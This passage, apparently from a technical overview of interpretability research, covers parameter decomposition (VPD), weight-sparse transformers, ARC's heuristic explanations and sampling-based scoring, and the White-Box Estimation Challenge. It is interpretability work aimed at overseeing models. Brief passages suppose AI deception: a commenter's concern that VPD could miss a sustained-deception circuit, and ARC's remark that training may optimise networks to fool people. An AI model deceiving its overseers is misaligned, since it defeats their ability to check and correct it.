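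Stronger adversarial searches did much more damage. The KL divergence from the target was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. If a network stores many circuits in superposition, each unused circuit adds a little noise, some positive and some negative. A search could remove only the negative noise, leaving the positive noise to add up to a large error that never occurs in practice. To prevent this, they make the search use the same ablations on every text in a batch. The figures above already include that restriction, so they probably reflect real flaws in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible.

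### What the subcomponents reveal

Researchers usually study attention heads one at a time, but most of VPD's attention subcomponents span several heads. A head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several heads in a layer attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most of the others had little effect.

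Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. VPD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts when each method used its usual loss. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. However, those transcoders became much less accurate when the researchers inserted them into the model differently than in training. Some raised the model's loss on text by as little as 0.18 in the setting they were trained for, but by about 3 when each one received the output of the transcoders before it. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

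To test editing, the researchers changed one subcomponent's output so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers admit they chose a task that suited the method.

VPD identifies which weights matter on a given input, but not the full calculation they perform together. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but they point out that these graphs alone are not enough to compute the model's output.

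### Six parts or 150

VPD also provides a test of learned masks. Given "The princess lost", the target model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. The first search kept as few subcomponents as possible while preserving the prediction, as an ordinary learned mask does. The second also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial ablations of all the other subcomponents.

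| | Ordinary mask | Mask trained against ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with only these on | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability under adversarial ablation of the rest | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Some of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female, and the others use the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. The same subcomponents also work for "The lady lost". But this small circuit gives the pronoun a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that it omits the parts that favour other words.

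In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say that this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. The doubt is justified, but the comparison doesn't show that 150 is the right number. The larger circuit is even more overconfident, and its prediction also weakens under adversarial ablation. The test also used only one prompt, so the search may have exploited noise specific to that prompt. Edge Pruning fits its masks to match all of the model's predictions on many prompts, which should make it harder for a circuit to succeed by leaving out competing answers. An adversarial test of its circuits would show how much that helps.

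### Seeds, penalties and scale

Different random seeds give different decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD five times and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions subcomponents read and 0.48 for the directions they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output scored 0.35 to 0.44.

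The researchers reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that consistency matters less than faithfulness. This fits the earlier evidence that even tiny networks have many valid explanations. That possibility also makes it harder to call any one set of subcomponents the network's true mechanisms, and the prospect of finding those mechanisms was part of the method's original appeal.

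The number of subcomponents in use is much more stable. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than before. In transcoders, the number of features grew with the space available, and many of the extra features were narrower versions of old ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that only 2.7% of subcomponents in their smallest run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for one type of transcoder. This evidence is weaker because a match required a similarity above 0.5, and VPD's subcomponents seldom resemble those from another run that closely.

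The penalty weights still need tuning. If the importance penalty is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output badly. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. The frequency penalty also pushes toward fewer active subcomponents, so raising it may require lowering the importance penalty. Of the other settings, the two learning rates need the most attention.

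*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) provides the best evidence against the post's claim that parameter decomposition is more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. A language model then had to pick, from five texts, the one that did not activate the same subcomponent as the other four. It was right 20% of the time, which is no better than chance.

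Their own method reached 62%. It links each subcomponent to a feature of the model's activations, as in a sparse autoencoder, and switches the two on and off together. Its main losses are

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

where y is the weight matrix's output, r is the activation that supplies the features, and ŷ and r̂ are the reconstructions. The first term gives the subcomponents a training signal right where they act, while VPD's signal has to come back from the end of the model. Adding this term to VPD improved its results, but it still did worse than the new method. Cao and colleagues also applied their method to a matrix in Qwen-3-8B.

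Cao and colleagues, who developed the rival method, tested VPD here on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had used it to decompose a whole model at once. The new method also drops the ablation losses, because Cao and colleagues found that they had mixed or negative effects. Its subcomponents are easier to recognise than VPD's, but a subcomponent with a clear theme may still not be safe to remove when it is inactive. Neither group has yet decomposed a whole model of this size and shown that the result withstands adversarial ablation.

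A commenter on the post raised a different worry, that VPD might miss a circuit for sustained deception because it looks for parts that matter on few tokens, and such a circuit might be active almost all the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD found the attention subcomponents described above even though they are important on nearly every token. The researcher conceded that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if they were all active on every token. It would probably find the deception circuit, but might not be able to distinguish it from everything else that is always active.

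### Networks trained to have few weights

Developers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most weights constrained to be zero. They then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could do a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with a similar loss on text. Ablating only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

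*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a recognisable role for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, but not for the weights of dense models, including the small pretrained model Pythia-70m.

Parameter decomposition produces components that add up to the weights of an existing network, while a weight-sparse transformer is a new network that may solve the same task differently. Its small circuits are therefore not evidence about how a dense model works. Gao and colleagues try to connect the sparse and dense models with bridges, which are linear maps between their activations. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that text prediction still works when the computation passes through some layers of each model. This makes the sparse model a better guide to the dense one, but two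 layers can be interchangeable for predicting text and still compute their outputs in different ways.

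## Scoring a mathematical explanation

People still have to interpret the parts that circuits and parameter decompositions produce. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations, which it calls advice, that need to be usable only by a mechanistic estimator. ARC contrasts this full, algorithmic understanding with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek.

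Suppose a detector calls an output catastrophic only when three conditions hold. Each holds one time in a million, and the advice establishes that they are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. But the estimate depends on independence. If the conditions had a common cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

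### Why proofs are too demanding

A proof would remove that risk. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Each model gives a number more than three times as much attention as the next smaller number, and copies whatever it attends to. The researchers used this to prove minimum accuracies without trying every input.

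| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row shows that a model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. The proof in the last row saves more computation by assuming the worst about how parts of the network combine. It also needs a trick for adding up the worst cases carefully, without which about the same amount of computation proves an accuracy of only 34.9%.

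Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a kind of ablation in which the unexplained parts of a network take whatever values most reduce its performance. Small errors can then grow very quickly. The attention in the models they studied depends on a product of four matrices, and replacing that product with one simple pattern, which accounts for nearly all of it, does little harm. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof gave no useful bound on accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across layers.

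The bounds reflect understanding to some extent, since the same proof gave higher bounds for models whose attention was closer to the single pattern. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) called provable guarantees for large networks unworkable, although ARC had supported the research. A proof has to account for every interaction between parts, including the incidental ones, and it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because nothing suggests otherwise, but ARC considered a proof out of reach.

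### The presumption of independence

A heuristic explanation assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and gives a best guess on that basis. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the basic rule. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

where E is the average. Their main example is pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs, and the number would grow without limit as N grew.

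The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is false because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Heuristic conclusions are therefore defeasible, meaning a new argument can overturn them. For primes that differ by 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. One correction is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime.

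The estimate for the example network also needs a correction. Each of its units is active half the time, so if we presume they are independent, we estimate that both are active a quarter of the time. Adding the advice that the units depend on the same difference with opposite signs lowers the estimate to the correct value, 0.

Christiano and colleagues want a general algorithm for such reasoning, which they call a heuristic estimator. It resembles a proof checker, except that it always returns a best guess and revises that guess with each new argument. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and it should accept proofs as arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict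 its own errors.

A valid argument would sometimes make even a perfect estimator less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the first estimate of their sum is 0. If A is 1 and the other two are −1, the sum is −1, but a proof that A is 1 moves the estimate to 1. Someone who chose arguments to mislead could exploit this, and a badly designed training process might too.

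The approach relies on the no-coincidence principle, which says that when a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason that can be stated as an argument. The evidence for this comes from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1, and mathematicians found a heuristic explanation decades later. Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved number theory problems and estimated that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75% of the full list. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments by an informal standard.

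ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the models that pick the largest of four numbers, which estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its accuracy estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven minimums were.

### Surprise accounting

Heuristic arguments need a score, because otherwise an explanation could include any convenient assumption. ARC's 2024 proposal, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a fact is once the explanation is known, and charges for the explanation too:

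total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The surprise of the explanation counts how often it depends on something being true for no apparent reason.

ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and each half has seven gates, some AND and some OR, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The rows below are cumulative.

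| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

1. With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise.
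2. Saying that the final gate is an OR and not an AND costs one bit. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.
3. There are 15 pairs of matching wires in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both wires have one or neither does. Stating this costs 15 bits. It implies a correlation of −0.125 between the halves, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125.
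4. The AND and OR gates are swapped between the halves in all seven pairs, which costs seven more bits. One half is now exactly the negation of the other, and "A or not A" is always true.

The third step uses 15 bits and improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but it makes the large gain in the fourth step possible. A search that took only steps that clearly improved the total could stop at 107 bits and never find the explanation.

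Checking all 256 inputs would prove that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but it would be a poor explanation. Christiano and colleagues had already argued that every line of an exhaustive proof seems to work out by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it proves. They suggested scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact, minus the explanation's length, though they thought length was too crude a measure.

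Someone who knows how much selection produced a behaviour can know when to stop looking for structure in it. ARC built this circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to get the other, so there is no more structure to find unless something lined up by chance. For a network that has memorised facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

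The weakness of the method is that the surprise of each part depends on which alternatives were possible. The OR gate has one bit of surprise only because the alternatives are AND and OR. If it could equally well have been any of four types, it would have two bits. The alternatives seem natural in the circuit, but there is no agreed list of them for the weights of a language model, so the model's total surprise has no definite value.

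### Accuracy against random sampling

ARC's later standard avoids that choice by comparing the estimator with random sampling that uses the same computing time. If researchers run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of one output divided by N. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) divides every squared error by that variance, so N random runs have an expected score of 1/N for any network. An estimator meets the standard if it scores 1/N or lower in the time those N runs take.

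ARC conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network design, θ its weights, x a random input and c a randomly chosen question, which ARC calls the context. The principle says that for every design there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is advice π, that meet these conditions for every tolerance ε above 0:

- **Length:** the advice is no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor, so |π| ≤ O(|θ|).
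- **Running time:** the estimator takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- **Error:** E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- **Method:** the estimator is mechanistic.

For example, if ε is 0.1, the estimator can take roughly as long as 100 runs, and its average squared error must be at most a hundredth of the average variance. The principle is only that suitable advice exists. In a stronger version, an algorithm can find that advice while the network trains, using a similar amount of computation to the training.

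### Random questions

The random question c rules out advice that only records the answer, which ARC's first statement allowed. If the example network's inputs can only be whole numbers from 0 to 3, its average output is 1.25, and that number alone would have been perfect advice under the first statement.

Now suppose each question adds a different number c to x1 before the network runs. The advice "1.25" is right when c is 0, but when c is 1 the average output is 1.5. A description of how x1 − x2 is distributed works for any c. The advice could instead list the answer to every possible question, but with enough questions the list would exceed the length limit.

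The error condition applies to the average over questions, so the estimator may do badly on a few. ARC can't require accuracy on every question because a question could contain a complicated program. The advice has to be fixed before anyone chooses the question, so it could not explain that program.

### The example network against 100 samples

With whole-number inputs, x1 − x2 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.5. Suppose the advice gives these two numbers and says that the second unit uses the same difference with the sign reversed. The estimator can treat the difference as Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ averages σ/√(2π), so the two units together give

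2 × √2.5 / √(2π) = 1.26

The exact value is 1.25. An average of 100 random runs has a standard error of about 0.10, and it would typically take about 7,000 runs to get as close as the Gaussian estimate. The Gaussian method also works for other questions. For example, when c is 1, it gives 1.51, and the exact value is 1.5.

A proof based on the same mean and variance, plus the fact that the difference lies between −3 and 3, can show only that the average output is between 0.83 and 1.58. The Gaussian estimate is far more precise because it assumes the distribution is Gaussian, while a proof must cover every distribution consistent with those facts.

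This comparison makes the estimator look slightly better than it is, because running all 16 possible pairs of inputs gives the exact answer. On the original continuous range, it is impossible to try every input. There the Gaussian estimate is 0.98, the exact value is 1, and sampling needs about 960 runs to be as accurate. The Gaussian estimate also does not improve when the estimator has more time, so it fails the error condition once ε is small enough. Better advice, such as the exact distribution of the difference, solves that problem.

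### One hundred outputs of 1

ARC gives an example in which a mechanistic estimator's answer looks absurd. A network takes n-bit inputs, and there is a rough argument that its average output is 0. The advice contains no other information about the network's structure. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 when n is 20.

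The average is a sum over 2ⁿ inputs, divided by 2ⁿ. The estimator now has 100 terms of the sum. It has no structural argument linking those inputs to the others, so its estimate for the others stays at 0. If the network always outputs 1, the resulting average is far too low. ARC responds that there would then be a short explanation of why the network always outputs 1, and that the advice should contain it. The bad estimate shows that the advice is incomplete, which sampling would not reveal because it would give the right average anyway.

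### Why only match sampling

An estimator that uses a network's structure should beat sampling, but some behaviour has no structure left to use. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends on only ten of them and looks random across the 1,024 settings of those ten. Advice can identify the ten bits, but the estimator still has to check the outputs one by one. If it has time for only 512 checks, it can assume that half of the remaining outputs are 1. Its expected squared error is then 1/8,192, compared with about 1/2,048 for 512 random runs. This advantage is modest, and better advice can't increase it much because the unchecked outputs have no pattern to describe.

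However, matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak guarantee for rare disasters. If a failure has probability p, always answering 0 gives a squared error of p², while sampling with N random runs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. As Wu and colleagues point out, answering 0 therefore does better than sampling once p is below about 1/N. With a budget of a million runs, an estimator could meet the error condition for every failure rarer than about one in a million by reporting a probability of 0.

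ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would greatly outperform sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this. For rare events, it is better to measure the error relative to the probability itself, as Wu and colleagues do in a separate test.

### What "mechanistic" means

Without the condition on method, random sampling alone would satisfy the principle. The conjecture therefore depends on the meaning of "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. ARC usually explains it as a rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, each of its parts and anything computed from them. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator must not treat them as correlated in general for that reason.

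ARC illustrates the rule by estimating the average, over all numbers up to 2³⁰, of a function λ that is 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone evaluates λ on 1,000 of these numbers and the values add up to 40. The sampling estimate is 40 divided by 1,000, or 0.04. To make a mechanistic estimate, they would presume that λ averages 0 and that its values are unrelated, and so divide 40 by 2³⁰ to get about 0.00000004. The mechanistic estimate is better here because mathematicians have proved that λ is 1 for about half of all numbers, so the true average is close to 0.

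The estimator may use random values for the 1,000 numbers, since the rule limits only what can be inferred from them. A method can also avoid randomness without being mechanistic. Christiano and colleagues point out that a fixed list of random-looking inputs would give much the same estimate as random ones, and would explain just as little about why the answer is what it is.

ARC's rule differs from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's causal-mechanistic criterion, which requires a chain of causes from input to output. Running a network on every possible input satisfies ARC's rule because it leaves no input unchecked, but it doesn't trace any causes. The Gaussian estimate would arguably fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ontic criterion, since it relies on a bell curve that the network doesn't contain.

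ARC also makes an exception for data. It accepts sampling for questions about the world, such as how often people ask a network for help with homework, because nobody can deduce the answers from the network's weights. ARC treats the network and the world differently because training has optimised the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in that way. The distinction is sensible, though ARC admits that it fails if someone has poisoned the data.

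An informal rule is good enough when researchers design an estimator by hand and can see which assumptions it depends on. It is harder to enforce when gradient descent produces the advice. If training rewards only accuracy, the advice could fill up with averages measured on samples, so that the estimator is really sampling under another name. An estimator that beats random sampling could still be doing this. Wu and colleagues also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. Its squared error was up to ten times smaller than that of ordinary sampling, although it also relies on unseen inputs resembling those already sampled.

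### What the two scores reward

Surprise accounting rewards short explanations, while the sampling standard rewards quick and accurate answers. In the Boolean circuit, the 23-bit explanation does well on both. Running all 256 inputs has no value under surprise accounting, but it meets the sampling standard whenever the budget allows 256 runs. The sampling standard also gives no credit for making the advice shorter than the length limit.

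The scores can also disagree in the other direction. ARC notes that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to specify everything about AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. Few explanations could be shorter, but an estimator using this one would have to repeat the whole training process, which would take far longer than the sampling standard allows. The 2024 form of surprise accounting does not count that time.

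The two scores also cover different ranges of behaviour. Surprise accounting starts from one fact, such as the circuit always outputting TRUE, and an explanation can score well without helping with anything else. The sampling standard tests the same advice on many random questions, so an explanation made for a single result is less likely to satisfy it. The scores can still be useful together. *candle-mi 0.1.8*, a software library for interpretability, implements both for testing explanations of the small models in ARC's AlgZoo.

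In 2024 ARC proposed using total surprise as a loss and minimising it by gradient descent. That would require first settling the list of alternatives. Error relative to sampling needs no such list, but it requires the true answer. Wu and colleagues estimated the true answers for their small networks with about 17 billion random runs. If a failure is too rare to appear in that many runs, nobody can measure the estimator's error on it directly, so confidence in its answer has to come from its accuracy on more common events.

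## Building a mathematical explanation while the network trains

Advice is useful only if it can be found, so the stronger version of the matching sampling principle, which ARC calls "train and explain", uses an explaining algorithm that follows the target network's training and keeps the advice up to date.

### Train and explain

Let s be the random bits that training uses, for instance to set the starting weights and choose the examples at each step. The training algorithm T turns s into the finished weights, θ = T(s). The explaining algorithm A turns the same s into advice, π = A(s). Because A has s, it can follow every step of T.

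ARC conjectures that every network design M has a mechanistic estimator G, with the same time limit as in the main version, and that every T has a matching A, such that these conditions hold for every tolerance ε above 0:

- **Explaining time:** A takes no longer than training, up to a constant factor, so Time(A) ≤ O(Time(T)).
- **Error:** E_c,s[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c,s[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

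The main version of the principle requires accuracy for every set of weights, averaged over the random questions c. This version also averages over s, so the estimator may be inaccurate after an unlucky training run. The two versions are equivalent if T and A have unlimited time, because T can then pick the worst weights and A can pick the most helpful advice.

If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe. But the condition would also allow an explainer that took 50 times as long as training.

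Suppose that, as the example network trains, the incoming weights of h2 gradually become the negatives of the incoming weights of h1. The explainer would add this relation to the advice as it appeared, and the estimator would stop treating the two units as independent. ARC wants the advice to be no longer than the weights, partly so that updating the advice takes about as long as updating the network.

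The plan depends on the uncertain assumptions that every surprising behaviour has an explanation and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour.

### Does every surprise have a reason?

The no-coincidence principle is that there is always a reason for an outcome that would be extremely unlikely by chance. ARC illustrates it with reversible circuits, which send every input to a different output. Even fairly small random reversible circuits are thought to behave like random shuffles of the possible inputs. Five bits allow 32 inputs and 32! ways to shuffle them, so the chance that a random circuit leaves every input unchanged should be about 4 × 10⁻³⁶. Someone who found a circuit that did this would expect a reason, such as its second half undoing its first.

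ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a formal conjecture. It considers reversible circuits with 3n bits and asks whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. A typical circuit should therefore have about 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that an efficient checker exists with these properties:

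- For every circuit that has no such input, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

A checker that accepted everything would have only the first property. A checker that required a complete proof would have the second, but it might lack the first because the shortest proof could be extremely long. The conjecture is that a checker can detect the relevant structure without a proof of everything that follows from it. The conjecture is precise enough for mathematicians to prove or refute, but it concerns only whether explanations exist.

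### Is explaining as easy as training?

ARC expects that an explainer can find adequate advice under whatever time or memory limits apply to the training algorithm. ARC reasons that training builds structure through many small changes, so an explainer that sees each change never has to discover the whole structure at once. This is the less certain of the two claims, and ARC's executive director gave it a chance below 50%.

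An explainer may also have to report facts that nobody can check. Suppose a training algorithm draws 1,000 random functions, each consisting of 1,024 coin flips, and keeps the one with the highest average. A typical function averages 0.5, give or take 0.016, but the best of 1,000 averages about 0.55. Nothing in the selected function's structure explains the difference. An explainer that runs during the selection can state in the advice that this function was the best of 1,000, but the estimator has to rely on that claim without being able to check it.

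ARC is comfortable not requiring the estimator to verify its advice, because the error condition already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. Requiring verification would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed time by the number of weights, which ARC doubts is feasible. The choice makes sense for a developer who runs the explainer, but an outsider would have to trust the advice as well as the estimator.

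### When the finished weights are unreadable

Even if an explanation exists, it may be hard to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, as the example network and the alternative 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2 do, no efficient algorithm could tell which was which after both were scrambled.

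ARC infers that examining a network scrambled in this way would reveal nothing about the original algorithm beyond its inputs and outputs. The formal definition guarantees slightly less, but in the worst case, still no practical analysis of the finished weights would reveal how the network worked.

ARC proposes building the explanation during training. Each new piece of structure enters the weights at a particular step, and the explainer can record it then. Whenever the network learns a fact, the explainer adds it to the advice given to the estimator. If a network learned that a chemical would improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer, the estimator could use this fact too, even if no human knew it. ARC thinks that extracting all such facts from a finished network would be completely infeasible.

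ARC considers it very loosely correct to describe this as training a second model that is honest by design. It expects that developers would use the second model to align an ordinary network, then deploy the ordinary network for economic reasons.

Watching training is a reasonable response to obfuscation, but an auditor who receives only the finished weights can't run the explainer. Nobody has yet shown that an explainer can recognise structure as it forms, either. ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

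### Problems with nothing to explain

ARC has had the most success with problems that involve no learning, where the estimator needs no advice. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for several of these problems, such as estimating how often a random input satisfies a random logic formula. Another is estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the positive side of k random planes, which is also the chance that a random one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros.

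For the planes, the estimator starts with the constant function 1. For each plane in turn, it sets the current function to 0 on the negative side and replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial. After the last plane, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. ARC reports that this method competes with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC doesn't yet have a general solution for planes drawn from less symmetrical distributions, or for planes that a learning algorithm has chosen.

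### Cumulant propagation

For random networks with several layers, ARC uses cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance when two quantities are involved. Higher cumulants describe how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method works through the network without running it on any input:

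1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, each variance is 1 and the rest are zero.
2. Pass them through the layer's weights. This step is exact, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow directly from those of its terms.
3. Replace ReLU with the polynomial that fits it best for a Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance, and use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants after the ReLU.
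4. Repeat for each layer and report the estimated mean of the output.

The computing budget determines how many cumulants the estimator keeps. A layer with n units has roughly n² cumulants that involve two units and n³ that involve three. In ARC's early sketch, the estimator keeps cumulants of order d if the budget allows more than n^d sample runs. With 256 units per layer, it would keep two-unit cumulants if the budget allowed more than about 65,000 runs, and three-unit cumulants if the budget allowed more than about 17 million.

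The example network shows what the higher cumulants contribute. With continuous inputs, treating x1 − x2 as Gaussian gave an average output of 0.98, when the exact value is 1. The difference has a variance σ² of 1.5 and a fourth cumulant κ₄ of −1.35, because its tails are thinner than a Gaussian's. A standard correction multiplies the estimate by

1 − κ₄/(24σ⁴) = 1.025

which raises it to 1.0016. Random sampling would typically need about 187,000 runs to be that accurate, compared with 960 for the uncorrected estimate.

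ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises how sampling compares with cumulant propagation for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with a fixed number of layers of width n. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. This result holds when ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as the width grows. It omits constant factors, so it guarantees that cumulant propagation is faster once the network is wide enough, but doesn't specify how wide that is.

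The researchers tested random networks with four hidden layers of width 256. Their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

The guarantee also gets weaker with depth. Wu and colleagues don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows, or as the required error approaches zero for a narrow network.

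### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest focused on depth, announced in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Entrants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Any method was allowed, but AIcrowd expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic.

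In Phase 1, the networks had 32 layers of width 256, and the budget allowed roughly 65,000 ordinary runs. The most successful methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, helps explain why. The benefit of ARC's third-order version of cumulant propagation fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. Errors in the estimated means stay about the same size as they pass through a layer, so the errors from all 32 layers add up. Multiplying the final estimates of a simpler version by about 0.992 cut the squared error roughly threefold, but nobody could derive that number.

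The networks' shape mattered too. jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311 entrants, measured the depth at which sampling overtakes analytic methods and found it was about 24 layers for width 64 and more than 48 layers for width 1,024. The Phase 1 networks were almost exactly at this crossover. Large language models are much wider than they are deep, which is encouraging for ARC, but the measurements cover only networks with random weights.

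One of the strongest published approaches estimated the network's average output from carefully chosen inputs. In these networks, doubling the length of the input doubles the output, so the average over lengths has an exact formula and only the average over directions has to be estimated. Two teams independently chose the same fixed set of 66,048 very evenly spread directions. By ARC's rule, this approach isn't mechanistic because it assumes that the other directions behave like the chosen ones.

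Several teams found that analytic methods were more useful for correcting samples than for replacing them. If the formulas give the true mean of an intermediate activation, the difference between the sample mean and the true mean indicates how unrepresentative the sample is. One team used this difference to correct its estimate of the network's output, which reduced the estimate's variance by a factor of 2.39. The gain depends on the accuracy of the analytic mean.

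The census covers only methods that people chose to publish. One entrant counted 864 graded submissions that scored better than their own, almost none of which came with an explanation. For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and kept the budget at about 65,000 runs. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

### A formal test that failed

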